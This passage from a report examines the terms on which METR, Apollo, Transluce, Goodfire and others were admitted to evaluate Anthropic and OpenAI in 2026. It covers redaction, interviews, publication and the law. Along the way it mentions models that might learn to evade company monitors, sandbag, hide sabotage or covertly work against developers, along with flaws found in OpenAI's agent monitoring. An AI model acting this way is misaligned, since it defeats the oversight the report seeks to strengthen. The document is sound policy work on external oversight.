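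OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the team changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had not changed the tone of the Codex-Max and Sol reports because of OpenAI's review, although OpenAI had the right to approve them. So OpenAI seems to have had more influence on the wording of the report that it could only redact. The reason may be innocent, since this report was longer and its subject much more complicated, and some of the comments were probably useful corrections. But readers can't tell how much a company changed a report just from knowing that it had no veto.

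The authors knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but that they stand by their substantive claims. They also praise OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way.

OpenAI's terms were stricter for another project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on the premises and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

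OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

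The good reasons for keeping the details of a security flaw secret, and for delaying publication until the company has fixed it, do not explain why the evaluators could not tell readers that something was missing. The two projects overlapped in time and involved the same company and two nonprofits, yet only the Hugging Face report came with a redaction statement. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

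### The September pledges and the talks that followed

Pre-release tests cannot answer some of the questions outsiders now have. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught it and shared the incidents. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade the company's monitors. METR thought an ordinary pre-release test could not establish whether this had happened, because it gives evaluators too little access to the company's internal systems.

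Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, are meant to close this gap. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Reuters, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called a few days later for "editorial independence". OpenAI added that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

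In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one of Reuters' sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

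Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

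OpenAI's answer leaves room for extensive control. Reuters had also seen a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. As with the Facebook contract for universities, the effect of this restriction depends on how broadly "confidential" is defined. A third source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, the amount of computing power used in a training run may be a trade secret, but an evaluator may need to know it to judge how far a new model could exceed the last one.

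The account of the talks relies on anonymous sources, who may have had reason to pressure the companies. But the companies' replies support much of it, and the terms Anthropic announced a few days later fit it well.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced the agreement with METR and a system of three tiers, which Reuters describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Known evaluator |
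|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly | – |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's six embedded staff can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Access to practices matters because an evaluator who is allowed to study only the model cannot report that the company broke its own rules. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR had already reviewed an unredacted Anthropic risk report and publicly assessed the redactions.

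Press accounts differ on what Anthropic can redact. Reuters reports that METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, while UA.News reports that Anthropic can have these three categories removed from a report. Both may be right, since METR could come across a detail of the architecture in a document about something else. If these are the only grounds for redaction, Anthropic has accepted a much tighter limit than OpenAI, which could remove anything non-public from the Hugging Face report. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work.

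According to UA.News, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison overstates the strength of the oversight in one respect, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank inspectors' reports are usually confidential, so METR's arrangement is better for informing the public than for forcing a company to change.

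SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. A right to redact would be enough to keep hazardous details out of the public version. A right of approval also lets Anthropic hold back a criticism that contains no hazardous information, such as a finding that it had tested too few experts to support its verdict. So if SecureBio publishes nothing on a model, readers should not conclude that it found nothing wrong.

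Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, although the details of access and reporting were still undecided. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements at length. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's two best-documented ones. A dash means that neither Mowshowitz nor the press reports cited in this section specify the term.

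| Agreement | Scope | Duration | Talking to staff | Redaction and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | – | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly; no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons | – | – | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Staff approved in advance; Apollo can ask for others | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
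| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests after initial training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Staff approved in advance | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | – | – | Goodfire will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

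METR's agreement with OpenAI covers only one reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and resources. It can sample from relevant checkpoints, read records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

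Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
3. Models have not tried it during use inside OpenAI.
4. Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Each will cover Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Readers may then see that Apollo doubts a claim without seeing why, but they will at least know that the evidence existed.

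Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the parties call this an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. If the engineer is not on the approved list and approached Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss the matter in substance. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report what it finds, subject to redaction. Without such records, it needs an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but apparently not what the engineer said.

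The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating someone else's story. An evaluator who published every rumour would soon lose access and credibility. But OpenAI can decline to confirm a true statement as easily as a false one, and readers can't tell which it has done. The rule is safer when Apollo has good records to check against than when few records exist, as with pressure on staff to finish a safety test quickly.

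### Objections to the OpenAI agreements

Most critics start from Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in a quote to Huo that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx wants interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Without interviews, evaluators have to know what to ask for, as academics had to in the Meta election studies.

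The choice of subjects can also be criticised. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Apollo's third claim, about models in internal use, comes closest to this subject, but it covers attempts at subversion and not how OpenAI responded to them.

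OpenAI also chooses the evaluators. In many cases it approves the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz thinks all four organisations are good choices, so the objection is mainly to OpenAI's power to pick different ones next time. He is less sure that Goodfire's project counts as an outside evaluation, since it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers and looks to him like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests it values its independence.

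An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it hardly needs OpenAI's fees. But no donor can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. METR's account of the claims it left out of the Frontier Risk Report is good evidence that she is right.

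Three former OpenAI safety researchers had the most direct knowledge. Mowshowitz reports that they had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had recently fired them. They argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, but nobody had a good answer. All three may be inclined to think badly of OpenAI because it fired them. But they had seen the negotiations from the inside, and their main complaint is easy to check against the published terms.

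The dismissals may affect what employees tell evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, though he does not claim to know whether this was justified. Either way, an employee who remembers the case may hesitate to tell Apollo anything that OpenAI has not cleared, even if the rules allow it.

### OpenAI's reply

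OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told Huo that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety.

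The agreements give evaluators considerably more access than OpenAI offered before. In 2025 evaluators typically tested a model through an API for a few weeks and needed approval to publish. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on OpenAI's premises for the Hugging Face team. They will also see training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which no API test could replace. The agreements still fall well short of Altman's promise and of the access METR has at Anthropic.

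Trade secrets justify some of the difference. Slack messages contain plans for future products and details of unreleased models, and an evaluator who reads them at one company may later work at a rival. This is a practical concern because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If there is a ban on working for two companies at once, it must apply to individuals. But Anthropic has the same kinds of secrets, and it still gave METR access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. To protect them, it excluded a few categories of information and redacted the report. OpenAI could therefore probably offer more access without giving away its most valuable secrets, although Anthropic's arrangement is too new to show whether leaks will follow.

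Because this is a trial, short projects are easier to explain than restrictions on interviews. A company can reasonably start with six weeks and one subject, and Transluce already expects to do a longer second project. But the company learns less about whether embedded evaluation works if the evaluators never try the parts it is worried about.

Apollo's reports will be the first good test of the terms. If Apollo started when the agreement was signed, its four months will end in March 2027. The most useful details will be how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, whether OpenAI let it speak to anyone outside the approved list, and which questions it could not assess. If OpenAI confirmed nearly everything, the restriction on interviews may have mattered little. If Apollo reports several refusals on the same subject, readers would have reason to doubt OpenAI's claims about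 it, even if Apollo could not publish what it had heard.

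## Setting better terms for access and publication

In 2026 evaluators and academics published several sets of proposed terms, so a researcher negotiating with an AI company no longer has to work from the company's draft alone. These evaluators and academics agree that outsiders should control their own conclusions, but disagree about how much of the evidence the public should see.

### What evaluators have asked for

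The best-known proposal is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that appeared on 18 September, six days after the pledges by Amodei and Altman. By October it had more than 200 signatories, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter sets five conditions:

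1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company does not retaliate for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with staff.

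The Forum also has a standard for ordinary evaluations, AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted early. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions, with questions about how an evaluation was run and conflicts of interest. It also says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

METR made its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That month, METR also set out how outsiders could assess the alignment of unreleased models. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that these assessors would ideally have the same access as an employee to code and infrastructure, including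 the training code and the company's simulation tools.

The broadest proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

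The letter and "Frontier AI Auditing" differ most on publication. The letter calls on companies to allow the public release of both findings and evidence, except for a few kinds of sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues would accept a summary or redacted version for the public, while the board, executives and sometimes a regulator get the full report. Academics need the letter's terms, because they can't base a paper on evidence that only a board has seen. On access, the letter asks for evaluators in every embedded evaluation to have the same access as a privileged employee, while Brundage and colleagues would adjust access to the audit's scope and level of assurance.

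The proposals share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the Forum, signed the letter and is one of Brundage's co-authors. Three people from METR are also Brundage's co-authors. Evaluators would also benefit from the better access and extra work the proposals would bring. But the companies' drafts serve the companies' own interests just as much, and a university can use these proposals to argue for its own terms.

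### A checklist for the contract

The terms below are in the order a researcher should settle them. Their wording is only a starting point for a university's lawyers.

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Question and access | "To test claim X, the company will provide model version Y, with raw chains of thought, for at least 20 business days." |
| 2. Confidential information | "Confidential information means the items listed in Annex A. It does not include findings, failure rates or conclusions." |
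| 3. Review deadline | "The company may request redactions within 15 business days. After that, the university may publish." |
| 4. Grounds for redaction | "The company may redact only items in Annex A, personal data and details that would help an attacker." |
| 5. Disclosure of limits | "The university may say what access it lacked, and where and why the company removed text." |
| 6. Disputes | "An expert named in Annex B will decide disputed redactions within 10 business days." |
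| 7. Retaliation | "The company will not end access, withdraw funding or sue because of a finding or a reasonable choice of method." |
| 8. Registration | "The university will publicly register the question, methods and publication terms before work begins." |

The first term prevents a project from going ahead without the access or time it needs. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days, a fifth of the time that AEF-1 suggests. The main drawback for the company is that holding back a finished model for 20 business days delays sales by four weeks. A company may therefore reasonably offer an earlier version first and let the researcher repeat the most important tests on the final one. The contract should also extend the researcher's deadline if access starts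 late.

A closed list of confidential items prevents the company from using its right to redact to block findings. If a model hid sabotage in 18 of 200 tasks, the company could still redact details of the model's architecture, but not the number 18. The drawback is that the company has to decide in advance what is secret, and it may forget something. The contract can let it add items before it hands over new material, but not after it has seen the results.

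A review deadline prevents the company from delaying a paper until the model is obsolete, or blocking it by not replying. The company then has to find lawyers and engineers to read the draft in time. If the paper describes a security flaw the company has not yet fixed, a longer delay is reasonable, but only for the passages that would help an attacker.

Narrow grounds for redaction prevent the company from removing a passage merely because it is embarrassing. The letter would allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is the weak point, since a company can describe almost any fact about its model that way. A contract should therefore name the trade secrets. It can also require the company to offer a substitute for redacted details where possible, such as stating that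 a training run used "two to four times" the computing power of the last one instead of giving the exact figure.

Of all the terms, the right to disclose limits is the least burdensome for the company, because researchers can say that a trade secret is missing without revealing it. This disclosure keeps readers from mistaking an incomplete report for a complete one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to such "meta-transparency" an essential part of the pilot. METR had less protection in its Frontier Risk Report, because companies could withdraw without public notice. METR concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

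Anthropic lets METR dispute redactions in public. This works for METR because journalists notice when it complains, but a doctoral student's complaint would probably go unnoticed. She needs a neutral expert, trusted by both sides, who can read the disputed text under a confidentiality agreement. The company would pay part of the fee and let the expert make the final decision. The rest of the paper should come out on time while the expert decides. Under the deadlines in the table, even a disputed passage takes only 25 business days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for dispute resolution, so a university can reasonably ask for one.

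A researcher protected from retaliation doesn't have to soften a finding to keep her access. The company loses an easy way to end an inconvenient project, but it should still be able to remove someone who leaks secrets or breaks security rules. The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. In a university agreement, the company could provide this by paying the whole grant at the start.

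The contract should also protect employees who talk to the researcher. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. A researcher can't judge who is right, but she can ask for a written rule on what staff may tell her.

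Registration lets readers notice when a study is never published. Without it, they cannot estimate how many unfavourable results are missing. Registration is not among the letter's five conditions, but some evaluators already do something close to it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states, before the results are in, what Transluce plans to assess, what it expects to publish and under what conditions its staff will work. A company may object that a public entry tells competitors about an unreleased model. The entry can omit the model's name until release, as long as it shows from the start that the project exists and when the full plan will become public.

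Few researchers will get all eight terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A researcher who has to choose should probably insist on the closed definition of confidential information, the deadline and the right to disclose limits. These three would let her publish her main result and tell readers what is missing. If the company refuses them, she may be better off studying a public model.

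### Deeper access without handing over the weights

Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to check claims about loss of control. Companies can grant much of this access while the weights stay on their own machines.

In a secure on-site room, a researcher works on a company computer and takes out only notes that the company has checked. This arrangement suits documents, source code and transcripts, which she needs to read but not to keep. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI in person for six weeks, which an academic with teaching duties may not be able to do. A company employee watching the room could discourage interviewees from speaking frankly, so interviews should take place elsewhere and in private.

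Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive facts to only part of the team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Two of six evaluators might learn how much computing power a model used, then tell the other four whether an estimate based on it is sound. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. The summary could omit something important, particularly if the company's own model writes it. Spot checks would help. If 5% of the summaries have a serious omission, an evaluator who compares 60 random summaries with the originals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95).

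For researchers who can't travel, a company could offer a research API with several tiers:

| Tier | Who can use it | What it adds to a normal account | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Anyone with a described project | Fixed model versions, more token probabilities | Limits on requests |
| Vetted | Researchers with an approved project | Raw chains of thought, prefilling, relaxed filters | Identity checks, limits on volume |
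| Restricted | Approved teams whose institution accepts responsibility | Helpful-only models, fine-tuning, measurements of activations | Logging, checks on outputs |

The lowest tier would solve many of the problems with repeating API studies, and it requires little from the company beyond keeping old versions available. The upper tiers need staff to review applications. Researchers would also have to worry that the company could learn from its logs how they test. If the company trained its next model on those tests, the model might pass them without being any safer, so the terms should forbid such training.

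The third approach is to send the researcher's code to the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe can detect deception from the model's activations. She first writes and tests her code on a model with public weights. The company inspects the code and runs it alongside the closed model on a machine with no internet connection. It then returns the probe's accuracy on each set of examples, but not the activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already runs researchers' experiments on model internals this way, though the models it hosts have public weights.

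A limit on the amount of output protects the weights well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If at most 10 megabytes of results can leave each week, copying the weights would take

10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 weeks,

or about 1,900 years. The limit does nothing for a trade secret that fits into one sentence, such as an unusual training method, so someone still has to check what the results reveal.

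The researcher also has to trust that the company ran her code on the right model. As a partial check, the code can repeat requests she has already sent to the public version and compare the token probabilities. Debugging is slow if she can't see the data, and she can't easily follow up a surprising result, so this approach suits a well-defined measurement better than an open-ended search for hidden behaviour.

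### What the law requires

Laws can impose terms that a researcher couldn't get by negotiating, but they mostly require companies to inform the public or a regulator. None of the AI measures in the table gives every qualified academic a right to study a closed model.

| Measure | Who gets information | Outside evaluation | Access for academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office gets full reports; the public gets summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | Expected, with exceptions | They can apply to be evaluators |
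| California's SB 53 | The public gets a safety framework and reports on new models; the state gets reports of serious incidents | Companies must describe any use of outside evaluators | No right |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | No duty to admit evaluators | No right |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor examines compliance; the public gets a summary | Yearly revenue above $500 million triggers an audit duty from 2028 | No right under the audit duty |

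The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers academics the most access. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Act itself does not require outside evaluation, but signatories to the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access after release to the most capable versions, including chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards. They have to publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

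The Code also contains several terms from the checklist. A signatory may not train on evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for responsible disclosure. Those rules normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. An academic can quote these promises in a negotiation even if her project falls outside the Code. But the company chooses the evaluators, and the word "adequate" is vague enough that it could choose very few.

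The European Commission has separate powers to evaluate models itself. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed EU rules under which the Commission could get every level of access that a provider's employees have. It cites METR's early test of OpenAI's o3, which used a setup METR considered "not robust to sandbagging by the model". These powers could give the regulator better evidence, but they don't entitle universities to see it.

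California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The report must include how far outside evaluators were involved, but developers can answer that none were. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from models in internal use. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A university could copy this redaction clause almost word for word.

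SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks and report them to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it would not clearly protect an engineer who told METR about a fault. That is another reason for the contract to include a rule on conversations with staff. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than the 15 days California normally allows.

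Illinois goes further on outside checks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028. These audits check whether a company did what it was supposed to do. A company could pass even if its tests are too weak to support its safety claims, so the audits will not replace research on the models themselves.

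The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It lists independent evaluation among its four measures, but Reuters notes that it does not say how companies should conduct the evaluations.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act shows what a legal right of access could look like. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, applies to a national regulator. She has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure and publish her results free of charge. If she qualifies, the regulator requests the data from the platform. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative,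 and the regulator then decides.

Under this system, the company neither chooses the researcher nor makes the final decision on her request. The system covers data held by large platforms, so it does not give her access to a helpful-only model or a chatbot's activations. A similar law for AI would need stricter security, because a leaked model can be used to attack many people, not just expose them as a leaked dataset can. A regulator could still vet researchers and settle disputes, while the experiments run on the company's machines.

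### Leaks and trade secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons not to publish everything relevant to safety. Both are good reasons to give evaluators more information than the public gets. The case for excluding evaluators on these grounds is weaker, but only if they can protect what they learn.

METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that the risk is real, although METR believes neither exposed sensitive information. The API key that attackers stole was for public models, so it gave them roughly what any customer can buy. A stolen key for a helpful-only model could have been much more dangerous. Companies can limit the damage from a stolen key by making keys expire quickly, work only from approved computers and allow a fixed number of requests. They can also keep the most sensitive material on their own premises,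 so that attackers who breach the evaluator get little of value.

The risk also depends on how many people already know a secret. If 500 employees can see a training method, giving six evaluators access increases the number by 1.2%. Such a small increase is a poor reason to refuse all six, but it would not reassure a company if the evaluators planned to join a rival the next month. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols also include one. For academics, a long ban could rule out ordinary jobs in their field, so their cooling-off period should cover specific projects and last only as long as the secrets matter.

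### Few evaluators, with close ties to companies

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. That is not many for the work requested in the letter. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and wider social harms such as addiction. If five companies each hired two organisations for each kind, they would need 40 separate engagements, many of them at the same time and with specialised staff.

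Brundage and colleagues warn that rushing to fill these places could produce box-ticking audits. They propose accrediting auditors and setting up a body to audit them, like the one that oversees accountants of US public companies. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators. A virology professor can judge a test on viruses without working for an evaluation company, but she may need help from people who know how to get a model's best performance.

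The shortage also makes independence harder to achieve. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties among AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism and the Forum's twelve member organisations. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund some of the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco.

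Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but doesn't show that they biased any findings, and an evaluator with a donor who fears AI may be more inclined to criticise a company than to flatter it. But he is partly concerned with public trust, which such ties can damage even if every finding is sound. He quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". NPR adds that, as METR itself disclosed, it works from a building that also hosts some AI company staff, and people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

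METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them as partnerships. METR accepted no payment for any of them. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models' weights. So far, METR has assessed closed models only with the developer's cooperation.

One of the letter's conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which also helps to sell Anthropic's tools to businesses. Unless that business is insignificant, the arrangement seems to break the condition. It is less clear whether it breaks Anthropic's own criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

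A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. If five companies paid equal shares, one that disliked a report could withdraw only a fifth of the money. But the fund would still depend on the industry, and a report that embarrassed all five could threaten it. A levy that a public body collects and distributes would be safer, because companies could not stop paying.

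Even if a company cannot cut an evaluator's funding, it can still refuse to renew the evaluator's access, and a voluntary agreement gives the evaluator no remedy. Kokotajlo therefore wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until such laws exist, universities would do better to agree on a common contract than to negotiate one by one, because a company could not then get weaker terms by choosing a more compliant university.
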